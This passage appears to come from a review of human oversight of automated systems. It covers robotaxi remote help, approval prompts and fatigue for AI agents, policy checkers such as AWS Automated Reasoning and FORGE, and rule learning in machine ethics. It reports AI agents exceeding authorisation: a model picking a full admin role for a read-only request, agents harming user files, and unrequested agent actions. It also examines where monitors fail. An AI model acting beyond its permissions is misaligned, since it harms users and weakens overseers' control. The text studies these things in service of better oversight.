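Siu and colleagues suggested showing people example behaviours and asking them to choose between specifications. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a similar method. A user who cannot write logic labels a few sequences of events as acceptable or not. In one example, a robot may pick something up and then deliver it, but may not do both at the same moment. The program finds formulas that fit these labels, looks for a sequence on which they disagree, and asks the user to label it. For the safe-distance rule, it might show dense traffic in which a new car cuts in every three seconds. A user who objects to the car following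 too closely for a whole minute rejects the faulty exception without having to read it.

*Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) describes a system in which a language model turns a requirement into STL, restates the formula in ordinary language and lets the user correct it. One user wanted a projector blind to stay closed for the next five minutes. The model wrote "eventually" where it needed "always", so its restatement was that the blind would be closed at some point in that time. The user objected, and the model's next formula was right.

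Ye and Yin tested this on 500 requirements for cars, drones, warehouse vehicles and smart homes. The best models got about 89% right on the first attempt and 99% after corrections. A strong model improved little when told only that it was wrong and should try again, so the content of the corrections mattered. Corrections barely helped the weakest model.

In that test, another language model played the user. In a smaller study with real people, participants accepted a formula within ten rounds in 92.5% to 100% of sessions with the four strongest models. Acceptance is a questionable measure if people tend to say "yes", as they did in the flag experiment. In a separate audit, experts found 629 of 634 accepted formulas correct, which is more reassuring. But the system's automated check had accepted those formulas, so the audit doesn't show how carefully a person would read the restatement. The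 method also cannot reveal a case that the user has not thought of, such as the dense traffic.

### When the car asks a person

People can also take part while the car is driving. A robotaxi has Level 4 automation, which means it drives itself within a limited area and nobody inside has to be ready to take over. Remote staff help when the car's software has low confidence in what to do.

Waymo, an American robotaxi company, reported more than 14 million trips in 2025, according to Jian and colleagues. Waymo has said publicly that its cars contact remote helpers, called "fleet response", when they cannot tell what a scene means, for example when traffic cones could be closing either of two lanes. The helper sees live pictures from the car's cameras and the objects it has detected, and can answer a question, mark a lane as closed or suggest a path, but does not steer. The car considers the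 answer along with its own observations and remains in control.

If the car waits for a remote helper's answer, the helper is in the loop for that one question. The car drives the rest of the journey without anyone's approval. The car's software also determines when to request help. As with any rule that defers on low confidence, the car will drive on without requesting help if it has confidently misread a bus.

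Waymo's cars have had problems with school buses. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. Jian and colleagues cite a 2025 investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, into how Waymo's cars performed around stopped school buses, and a 2025 recall report about violations at school bus stops.

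The rule itself is easy to write with another STL operator, U, "until":

G (bus ahead with lights flashing → (stopped U lights off))

Once the car has reached such a bus, it must stay stopped until the lights go off. The law is less vague here than it is about a safe distance, but compliance depends on the system recognising the bus and its lights.

A remote helper could supply that fact, but could also get it wrong. Suppose a car stops behind a bus and a helper is asked whether the bus's lights are flashing. Misled by strong sunlight in the picture, the helper answers "no". If the car accepts the answer, the rule's condition is false, and a monitor using the same facts would let the car pass. The helper would have disabled the safeguard by accident. A cautious design could let remote staff make the car stop but not let them cancel a warning from its own sensors. Cars would then sometimes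 get stuck behind buses whose lights they had wrongly detected as flashing.

A driverless car that gets stuck can also be dangerous. Jian and colleagues cite a news report that a Waymo car stopped illegally and blocked emergency crews, and reports that a robotaxi from the Chinese company Baidu stopped inside an intersection and caused long queues. A shield that stops the car whenever it finds no lawful action could cause the same problems, so a car waiting for help needs an answer quickly. But the helper has to understand a scene that the car could not handle and that began before the helper saw it.

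Because minimum-violation planning deliberately breaks traffic rules, Halder and colleagues say that a safety operator or an automated checker should approve the manoeuvre before the car carries it out. Without approval, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. An operator who lets a car cross a solid white line has to decide whether this is one of the "exceptional cases" in the German rule, which is a legal judgment rather than a factual observation. The company can decide in advance which rules remote staff may relax and in what circumstances, and record the reason each time they do.

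## AI agents: approval prompts and written policies

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses a series of actions and carries them out through tools, such as functions that send an email, delete a file or pay a refund. Developers can make the agent wait for a person to confirm each action through an approval prompt. The people who supervise agents may then have to approve actions dozens or hundreds of times a day, whereas a robotaxi contacts remote staff only when its software has low confidence. Developers can also write a policy that code or logic outside the language model applies to each action, much as a runtime monitor does in a car.

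### One refund under both safeguards

Suppose, as an invented example, that a shop has an agent for refunds and a policy of two lines:

amount ≤ £100 ∧ days since purchase ≤ 30 → allow

otherwise → ask

A customer asks for an £80 refund 34 days after buying an item. Under approval prompts, the agent proposes the refund and a clerk clicks "approve" or "refuse". If the prompt shows only the customer's name and the amount, the clerk has to look up the order to learn that the purchase is too old. Under the written policy, a program checks the amount and the age of the purchase against their limits. The amount is within its limit, but the purchase is four days too old, so the program sends the request to the clerk with that reason attached. The clerk might then find that the parcel arrived a week late and approve the refund.

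A person decides this case under either method. A request for £80 on day 12, however, is paid at once under the policy but waits for the clerk under an approval prompt. If 180 of a day's 200 requests meet both conditions, the clerk makes 200 decisions under prompts and 20 under the policy. Under the policy, a human is in the loop only for those 20 exceptions, and whoever set the limits has decided the other 180 in advance.

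The check also needs reliable facts. If the agent reported the purchase date itself, any error by the language model would carry over into the check. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a gate that uses only tool results and the user's messages, never the model's claims.

### Approval fatigue

People who see many prompts tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is called approval fatigue. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, whose programming agent, Claude Code, has traditionally asked before running commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the share at 97%.

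A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Anthropic therefore ran a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, in which another language model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

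The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and none of their own code was at risk in the test environment. Both facts could have affected how carefully they read. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the agent and reports that teams using the automated check produce about 25% more code changes. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is very large, and the decline during a session is consistent with fatigue.

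Evidence from real use is less clear. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. A model graded the sessions, and people who choose manual approval may do different work. In an earlier test, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. Anthropic said then that the check was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

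*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking them. In 31, the prompt had shown a command but not what it would do to the files. Software practitioners studied in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) may have approved repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep working, so repeated approval is weak evidence that they trusted the agent more.

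### Do agents make people worse at overseeing them?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem goes beyond the number of prompts. A programmer who asks an agent to repair a website, for example, wants the repair finished but must also judge whether each step is safe. The steps arrive quickly and include plans, tool calls and long passages of reasoning. Few people can keep track of all this, so users rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan.

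Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony of automation to agents with the phrase "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that programmers who let an agent write their code become worse at noticing bad code, and that beginners may never learn to spot it.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. A tired reviewer is more likely to approve a confident summary or a plan that is easy to skim. Training on those approvals could therefore produce agents that write more such summaries and plans, which would weaken review further. The researchers present this as a risk and do not report observing the whole loop.

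The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Anthropic's test supports the claim about fatigue within a session. The claim about lost skill rests largely on research into other kinds of automation and AI. Mitchell and colleagues call one of these studies, of people writing essays with a language model, initial evidence. The Swedish radiologists seem to have kept their skill, but they regularly worked without the software, which is similar to one of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose.

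| Kind of remedy | An example |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's |
| Choosing what needs approval | The agent finishes a unit of work and the reviewer checks it as a batch |
| Monitoring the review | Managers plant known errors and see whether reviewers catch them |
| Training | Staff regularly do the task without AI |
| Workload | Staff take breaks and switch between tasks |
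| Role design | The reviewer doesn't benefit from approving, and has no output target |

Mitchell and colleagues have not tested this package, but some of Anthropic's figures bear on parts of it. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that people pay more attention to larger units of work. But a user may reject a sound plan because she wants something else built. Breaks might prevent some of the decline during a session, but testers missed more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands even early on. The same experiment shows that planting errors can reveal poor review, though Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data.

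They also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The reply is that a search engine returns pages to read, while an agent asks people to authorise actions. The second is that better explanations will be enough. The reply is that explanations can increase misplaced trust and cannot cure exhaustion. The third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. The reply is that nobody has shown this, and that training on people's preferences depends on the same weakened judgement.

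Anthropic's automated check poses a different challenge, because it catches more of the dangerous commands now, whatever happens to people's skills later. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks, but for matters that don't require judgement. A shop could use one to enforce the £100 limit. Anthropic's check goes further and judges whether the user wanted the action.

### Letting users write the rules

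Another of their remedies is to specify in advance what an agent may do without approval. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a version of this with 113 American adults who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven of the actions served the assigned tasks, and the other seven, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages, went beyond them.

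One group approved or refused every action. Another decided only on the actions that a language model passed to them. A third wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
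| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions to them, and then they usually clicked "approve". They had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. The most cautious people may have chosen "never" and so seen fewer prompts, which would raise the approval rate among the rest, but that cannot explain why the group as a whole blocked fewer actions.

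Several details weaken the result. The difference from the group with model review was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan also recruited some people only for the rule-writing group, after the initial random assignment. Unrequested actions were not always unwanted, since all 31 rule-writers who saw a prompt about calling the airport to confirm a flight approved it.

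The choices were also much coarser than the shop's policy. Under "ask before spending money", a person still has to decide each time, while the shop's limits of "at most £100 and at most 30 days" settle 180 of the 200 refunds in advance. The study is therefore better evidence against vague rules than against written policies in general.

### From a policy document to a verdict

Businesses usually write their policies in ordinary language, so the policies have to be translated into rules. In one method, a language model translates the document into logic and a person checks the translation. The statement or action in question is then translated into the same logic, and a solver decides whether it agrees with the rules.

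Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a service of this kind called Automated Reasoning checks. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain how it works. The software splits the document into passages, and a language model turns each into variables and rules. Another part of the software combines the results and merges variables that mean the same thing. Experts can read the rules as logic or as "if … then" sentences, and test them on examples. At the shop, the finished service could give these verdicts on a chatbot's answers:

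| Chatbot's answer | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "You paid £80 12 days ago, so you qualify for an automatic refund." | Valid | It follows from the rules |
| "You paid £80 34 days ago, so you qualify for an automatic refund." | Invalid | It contradicts the rules |
| "You paid £80, so you qualify for an automatic refund." | Satisfiable | It depends on the date |

The last verdict is useful when an answer sounds right but leaves something out. In An and colleagues' example, a visitor over 65 wants to enter a park in the low season with $35.40. The policy has a low-season price, a 40% discount for older visitors, a $10 fee for using a discount, and 10% tax. Under these rules entry costs $35.75, so a chatbot answers that the visitor doesn't have enough money. But the policy also lets visitors buy credits at 60 cents each and use them as dollars for up to half the price, which reduces the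 discount to 25%. Buying 15 credits brings the total to $35.34. The solver finds this case and returns "satisfiable", because the visitor may or may not be able to enter. Two Claude models from 2025 had accepted the chatbot's answer.

The chatbot's words need translating too, and a language model can misread them. Amazon's service has several models translate each answer, and the solver compares the translations. By default, all of them must agree. AWS advises customers to describe each variable in detail, because a language model may misinterpret a vague description. If the shop's variable is just "days", for instance, the model may count from the delivery when the policy counts from the purchase.

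### What Amazon's 99% means

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The nearest figure in its researchers' paper is 99.4%, for what they call soundness. They define this as 1 minus the share of all decisions that were wrong "valid" verdicts, so a program that never answered "valid" would score 100%.

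In that test, the service approved only 10 of the 558 invalid statements, but it also approved only 169 of the 1,131 valid ones (14.9%). Its overall accuracy was 42.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked to judge the statements directly with extended reasoning, approved 55% of the valid statements but also 49 of the invalid ones.

An and colleagues chose this trade-off deliberately, because a wrong promise of a refund can lose a company money and trust. They also want chatbots to use the solver's feedback to revise rejected answers. But if a shop sent every unapproved answer to a clerk, the clerk would also have to read most of the correct ones, and would again spend the day clicking "approve".

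### A valid proof of the wrong rule

Suppose the shop's document contains this sentence: "A refund needs approval if it is over £100 or the purchase is more than 30 days old." The language model writes "and" where it should write "or":

needs approval ↔ (amount > 100 ∧ days > 30)

The symbol ↔ means "exactly when". The solver receives the request for £80 on day 34. Since 80 is not more than 100, the part in brackets is false, and the solver proves that the refund needs no approval. The proof is valid, but it relies on a rule that the shop never made.

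Amazon's check would not catch this mistake, because it compares several translations of the chatbot's answer and takes the policy's rules as given. A person has to find it, but the capture-the-flag experiment suggests that people who read formal rules tend to accept them too easily. Concrete cases are easier to judge. The solver can generate them from the translated rules, and a clerk would see at once that "£80, day 34, no approval needed" is wrong. AWS recommends using both generated examples and sample questions and answers before a company puts a policy into use. An and colleagues describe expert review as optional, but skipping it would be unwise for a policy that decides payments, because the solver enforces wrong rules as strictly as right ones.

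### Checking what an agent does

Amazon's service checks statements. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe FORGE, an academic system that checks actions before they take effect. Its rules are in Datalog, a logic language first developed for querying databases. The shop's rule would look roughly like this:

Allow(a) :- Refund(a), Amount(a) ≤ 100, Age(a) ≤ 30

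The sign ":-" means "if" and the commas mean "and". When the agent tries to pay a refund, FORGE collects the relevant facts, applies the rules, and either allows the action or blocks it and gives the agent the reason. If one rule allows an action and another denies it, FORGE blocks the action. FORGE also records which documents and messages may have influenced each action. For example, one rule blocks an email to an outsider if the email depends on both an untrusted document and a confidential file.

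A language model can write these rules from a document, but Palumbo and colleagues warn that there is no formal guarantee the translation is correct. They check whether every requirement in the document has a rule and whether every rule has a basis in the document. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) reports gaps in its own translations for some of the subjects it tested.

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on simulated customer service with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All the agents had the company's policy in their instructions, and half of the trials also used FORGE. With FORGE, the share of airline tasks completed successfully rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, and the share of shop tasks from 86.3% to 87.4%, though Gemini did slightly worse on the airline tasks. The check typically took less than a millisecond.

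Stricter rules can also block legitimate work. In a security test with the older GPT-4o, one FORGE policy cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the agent completed only 62.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 83.7% without the policy. If a shop sent every blocked action to staff, they would get approval prompts for many ordinary tasks.

### What the rules leave out

Rules work well for facts that a program can look up. They can limit an amount, restrict who may use a tool, or require that a refund go to the right account. *interwhen* (2026) describes a checker, written by a language model, that compares a refund's destination with the original source of payment before the agent cancels an order. Rules can also govern the order of events. With the policy language in *Sapien* (2026), a shop could require the agent to record a returned item before paying the customer.

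It is harder to write a rule for whether an action serves the user's purpose. Suppose a customer writes on day 12, "My £80 kettle is broken, can you send another?" and the agent refunds the £80. The refund meets the policy's conditions on amount, date and recipient, but the customer asked for a replacement. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that an agent can respect its permissions and still go beyond its task. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes how a user's goal and an agent's actions can drift apart because the user leaves the agent to decide how to pursue the goal.

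The shop could add a rule that the customer must have asked for a refund. The rule would check a fact instead of a purpose, but something would still have to read the message and decide whether the fact is true. In FORGE's airline tests, one rule blocks a booking with luggage unless the user requested bags, which works because the designers foresaw that case. *Sapien* allows conditions in ordinary language and passes them to a language model. This covers more cases, but the result depends on how the model reads the message, and the logic cannot prove that reading correct.

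Language models can make such judgements to some extent. When an Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and the automated check blocked it because the role did not match the request. But in most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly classified an action as dangerous and wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, it treated a request to tidy up a proposed code change as consent to overwrite the project's history.

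The user knows the purpose, so an approval prompt can provide information that a £100 limit cannot, as long as it asks the right question. A clerk who sees "Refund £80?" will probably check the amount, which the program has already checked. The customer could settle the matter by answering "Would you like a refund or a new kettle?"

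## Medication reminders and kidney allocation: moral rules drawn from human judgments

When a patient refuses a pill, a care robot has to decide whether to accept her refusal or tell her doctor. No one is there to approve the decision, so designers can collect people's moral judgments beforehand and build them into the system. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, asked ethicists to judge sample cases and used software to derive a rule from their judgments. Another group asked members of the public to choose which patients should receive a kidney and turned their choices into scores.

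### A rule from three refused pills

In Scientific American, the Andersons describe a robot that uses an ethical principle to decide how often to remind a patient to take a medicine. The principle also determines when the robot defers to a person by notifying an overseer, such as a doctor. The robot weighs three duties: preventing harm, letting the patient benefit from the medicine, and respecting the patient's autonomy.

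Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe GenEth, software that derives such principles. For each case, an ethicist enters two possible actions, says which is better, and scores both on each duty, with positive scores for satisfying the duty and negative scores for violating it. GenEth then subtracts the worse action's scores from the better one's.

In each of three invented cases, a robot can either notify the doctor or accept a patient's refusal of medication. In the painkiller case, accepting scores 0 on harm, −1 on benefit and +1 on autonomy, while notifying scores 0, +1 and −1. Subtracting the scores for notifying from those for accepting gives 0, −2 and +2.

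| Medicine refused | Ethicist's verdict | Avoiding harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller for a mild ache | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Heart drug that is dangerous to miss | Notify | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Arthritis drug that could restore walking | Notify | 0 | +4 | −2 |

GenEth uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that searches for logical rules to fit a set of examples. It starts with a rule so loose that any action counts as better than any other. Swapping the two actions in a case reverses the signs of the differences between them and gives an example that the rule must reject. The software raises the minimum differences the rule requires until it rejects all the swapped cases. If this also excludes an original case, the software adds another clause, joined by "or", to cover it.

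After the first two cases, this rule would do:

harm ≥ 1

or (harm ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1)

Each word stands for the first action's score on that duty minus the second's. The rule makes the first action better if it prevents more harm, or if it is about as safe and doesn't override the patient. It would tell the robot to accept the refusal of the arthritis drug, which contradicts the ethicist's third verdict. A rule that fits all three cases is:

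harm ≥ 1

or benefit ≥ 3

or (harm ≥ −1 and benefit ≥ −3 and autonomy ≥ −1)

Suppose a woman refuses a blood pressure tablet, and missing it does no harm but loses a little benefit. Subtracting the scores for notifying the doctor from the scores for accepting her refusal gives 0, −2 and +2. This satisfies the last clause, so the robot accepts. After a week of refusals, the missed tablets become dangerous. Subtracting the scores for accepting from those for notifying now gives +2, +2 and −2, which satisfies the first clause, so the robot calls the doctor.

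The Andersons took the idea from the philosopher John Rawls. As they explain in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, published in Philosophy Now, he proposed generalising from intuitions about particular cases, testing the result on further cases and repeating the process. This may take only a few examples. MedEthEx, an earlier system of theirs, learned from four cases a rule that covered all 18 possible cases of one dilemma with three duties. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, consider the technique well suited to ethics because agreed examples are scarce and people need to be able to read the result.

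### The rule for taking control of a car

One principle that GenEth actually learned concerns a car that can take over from its driver. The Andersons gave it six cases. In one, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane for no visible reason, and the car should take control. In another, the driver is speeding to a hospital with a passenger, and it should not. GenEth produced five clauses:

lane ≥ 1

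or collision ≥ 1

or harm ≥ 1

or (speed ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −1)

or (lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1 and speed ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −1)

The words stand for staying in the lane, preventing a collision, preventing imminent harm to people, keeping to the speed limit and respecting the driver's autonomy. On the way to the hospital, taking control gains 2 on speed but loses 2 on harm, so the fourth clause does not apply. Leaving the driver alone gains 2 on harm and satisfies the third clause. The system can trace each clause to the case that produced it and cite that case as justification.

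A readable rule also lets other people look for faults. Suppose a driver swerves across the line to miss a child, and the car could steer back into the lane. Steering back is better by the first clause because it gains 2 on lane, but letting the driver swerve is better by the third clause because it gains 4 on harm. The principle ranks each action above the other because none of the six cases involved a conflict between staying in the lane and protecting someone's life.

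Anderson and Anderson say that the principle doesn't cover everything and that more cases would refine it. Adding the case with the child would probably change the first clause to "lane ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −1", which still fits the case with the drifting driver. But someone has to think of the child case, or run a solver that searches the clauses for such conflicts.

### Five ethicists answer 28 questions

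To test GenEth, the Andersons gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, whether to press a patient who refuses treatment, search and rescue, and driving. The ethicists' answers matched the system's in 123 of 140 cases (88%).

One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were also training cases, which the rules fitted by construction, so a list of stored answers would have done as well on them. Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023) point out more generally, in *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents*, that a machine could pass a moral test of this kind by memorising enough answers.

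The majority sided with the system on all 28 questions, and on 17 of them nobody disagreed. Most of the disagreement was about pressing patients who refuse treatment. Anderson and Anderson reply that a machine is less likely to handle such a sensitive question, and that machines should not decide where ethicists genuinely disagree. That limit is sensible, but it leaves the robot with the easier refusals. The test also included no patients, who might score autonomy differently from ethicists.

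The Andersons later worked with Vincent Berenz on a fuller version. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) reports both a simulated and a real robot. One design ranks six actions, including reminding, warning and charging the robot's battery, on seven duties. Warning a patient counts as −1 on autonomy and notifying an overseer as −2. On this scale, telling a doctor is twice as great an intrusion as a warning, and some patients would disagree.

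### Choosing between kidney patients

Some people who need a kidney have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible with them. A kidney exchange lets such pairs swap donors, either directly between two pairs or in longer cycles. The number of possible combinations grows so fast with the number of pairs that exchanges use software to find the best set of swaps.

Often several sets of donor swaps allow the same number of transplants. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two other patients have type B and donors of type A. The first patient can swap donors with either of the others, so one of the two type B patients must wait. With an ordinary algorithm, the details of the program determine which one.

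Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values*, wanted people's moral judgments to settle such ties. They first asked 100 online participants to name four attributes that a kidney policy ought to consider and four it ought not to. Age came up 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore, though the instructions had mentioned age as an example. The counts were 53 and 5 for health related to behaviour, such as diet and drug use, and 44 and 9 for general health. Whether the patient had dependents came fourth, with 18 and 5, and the researchers dropped it and every attribute ranked below it.

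They then reduced each of the three remaining attributes to two values, which made eight imaginary patients. Another 289 people saw all 28 possible pairs and chose which patient in each pair should get a single kidney.

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
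| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank players from the results of their matches. If two patients have scores p and q, the model puts the chance that a participant picks the first at

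p / (p + q)

For the third and fourth patients in the table, this is 0.103 / (0.103 + 0.070), or about 60%.

The adapted algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, ignoring the scores. Then, among the solutions of that size, it finds the one with the highest total score. It therefore never gives up a transplant to favour a preferred patient. Freedman and colleagues thought such a trade would be inappropriate because nobody in the survey had compared one patient with two.

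### How much a tie-break matters

Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of daily matching, 20 times with each algorithm. Both algorithms matched about 61.7% of pairs overall. The ordinary algorithm matched every kind of patient at about that rate, but the adapted one matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one.

The effect was almost entirely limited to pairs that are hard to match, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Other pairs had roughly the same chances under both algorithms.

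The researchers also replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, and the results barely changed, so only the ranking mattered. When the third and fourth patients compete for the same place, the algorithm always picks the 30-year-old who had five drinks a day, although by the model's estimate four in ten participants would have picked the 70-year-old. A lottery weighted by the scores would give the older patient a 40% chance, but the surgeons would have to tell patients that the choice was made by lot.

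Freedman and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept and advise against using their scores in a real exchange. Their online participants may not represent the public, and real patients have ages other than 30 and 70. The researchers think patients, donors and surgeons should help set the priorities.

### People who change their answers

When researchers put the same kidney allocation choices to the same people in repeated sessions, some answers changed, particularly on the hard cases. A survey that takes one answer from each person as that person's view would miss these changes. Freedman and colleagues had earlier conceded that moral judgments are inconsistent both within and between people, and that a learning system can therefore predict only some of them.

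How much this matters depends on how the answers are used. If 60% of people prefer one patient and 15% of all answers flip at random, the share falls to 57% (0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.15) and the ranking stays the same. Random changes of mind therefore do limited damage to a ranking pooled from hundreds of people. They do more damage to a model of one person's values, such as a doctor's, or to a system that models each person separately and combines the models' predictions by voting, an option Freedman and colleagues discuss. Changes in one direction are worse still. If a news story about alcohol changed the answers of a tenth of the participants, two patients ranked next to each other could swap places, and every later tie between them would go the other way.

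Pooling also doesn't settle which answer should count. Someone who changes her mind after thinking longer may have corrected a mistake or may be in a passing mood, and the survey can't show which.

Another objection is that people interviewed about such choices describe rules of thumb, doubts and missing information that a score doesn't record. Two participants might always choose the 30-year-old for different reasons, one thinking that a young patient will get more years out of the kidney, and the other that older people have already had their share of life. Their answers to all 28 questions could be identical, but they would disagree about a 30-year-old who has only five years to live. A model fitted to their answers would have no basis for choosing between the two reasons. The GenEth procedure has the same weakness, although an ethicist who gives a verdict on a case can add a duty that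 explains it.

### Moral judgment without written rules

A designer could avoid duties and attributes by training a network directly on people's verdicts. Delphi, from the Allen Institute for AI, is the best-known attempt. It learned from a large collection of moral judgments and returns a judgment when a user describes a situation in ordinary English. It can therefore respond to situations that no one scored beforehand, but a user who objects to an answer has no clause or attribute weight to dispute. A later version combines the network's judgments with explicit moral rules as constraints.

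Other researchers have tested combinations of this kind. Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, used 148 short stories about breaking a rule, such as jumping a queue to be sick. The language model GPT-4 read each story and filled in the morally relevant facts, and a simple formula turned these into a judgment. In one set of stories, a stranger offers a man called Hank money to damage his neighbour's property. The formula for the probability that people find this acceptable is

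1 / (1 + e^(−γ(offer − β × damage)))

Here "damage" is the cost of repair, β is the multiple of that cost that the offer must exceed, and γ sets how sharply opinion changes around that point. With β at 2, an offer of $1,000 makes $400 of damage more acceptable than not, because $1,000 is more than twice $400. A reader can see that the rule considers only the offer and the cost of repair, and can object that a neighbour might refuse at any price.

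The combined systems were no better than GPT-4 alone at predicting whether most people would approve. They were right on 83% to 84% of the stories, and GPT-4 was right on 84%. The combined systems were much better at predicting what share of people would approve, with an average error of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.29 for GPT-4. Part of that advantage probably comes from fitting their formulas to people's answers in the same studies, which was not done for GPT-4.

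The best result, 88%, came from formulas that used people's own estimates of the facts. GPT-4 estimated the cost of the damage more accurately than people, who often overestimated it. People presumably based their verdicts on what they believed, including their mistaken beliefs. A system meant to predict moral opinion should therefore copy those mistakes, but one meant to give good advice should not.

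Rules can also be used to check a language model's reasons. *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) presents Logic-Explainer, which prompts GPT-3.5 to explain why an act is wrong, translates the explanation into logic and uses a solver to test whether the conclusion follows. If it doesn't, the language model supplies the missing steps. After three rounds, 65% of the explanations for the easier statements were logically valid, compared with 23% when the model reasoned step by step without this process. For the harder statements, the figures were 55% and 10%. The model's accuracy at naming the violated moral principle rose by only three to five percentage points.

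In one of the paper's examples, the solver produces a valid proof that crushing a frog is wrong, but the proof depends on a loose word association. The proof requires the fact that crushing is physical harm. The solver derives this through "pushing force", which its word-similarity measure rates as 0.82 similar to "physical harm". By the same step, nudging a cat off a chair would violate the rule against harming animals, so the grounding of "harm" is no better than the list of word similarities.

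### Measuring blame

The computer scientist Vaishak Belle proposes to express philosophical concepts such as cause, intention and blame formally, and to learn the probabilities they depend on from data. He thinks that systems with a moral role probably need human oversight, but that handing critical decisions to people in an ad hoc way is not enough. People often learn that an action was critical only from its consequences, when it may be too late to correct it.

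He suggests using tractable probabilistic models for the learning part. With an ordinary model of how facts occur together, software can take impractically long to compute the answer to a question such as "how likely is harm if the robot stays silent?" A tractable model is structured so that the software can answer many such questions quickly.

In an invented example, a model learns from records of refused pills that 30% of patients in cases like this one came to harm when nobody told the doctor, and 5% when somebody did. By these figures, the robot's failure to tell the doctor raised the risk by 25 percentage points, which is one way to measure how far it is to blame. If the figures had been 30% and 28%, telling the doctor would have made little difference. Records alone can mislead, because carers may call the doctor only for the sickest patients, so the model also needs to represent cause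 and effect.

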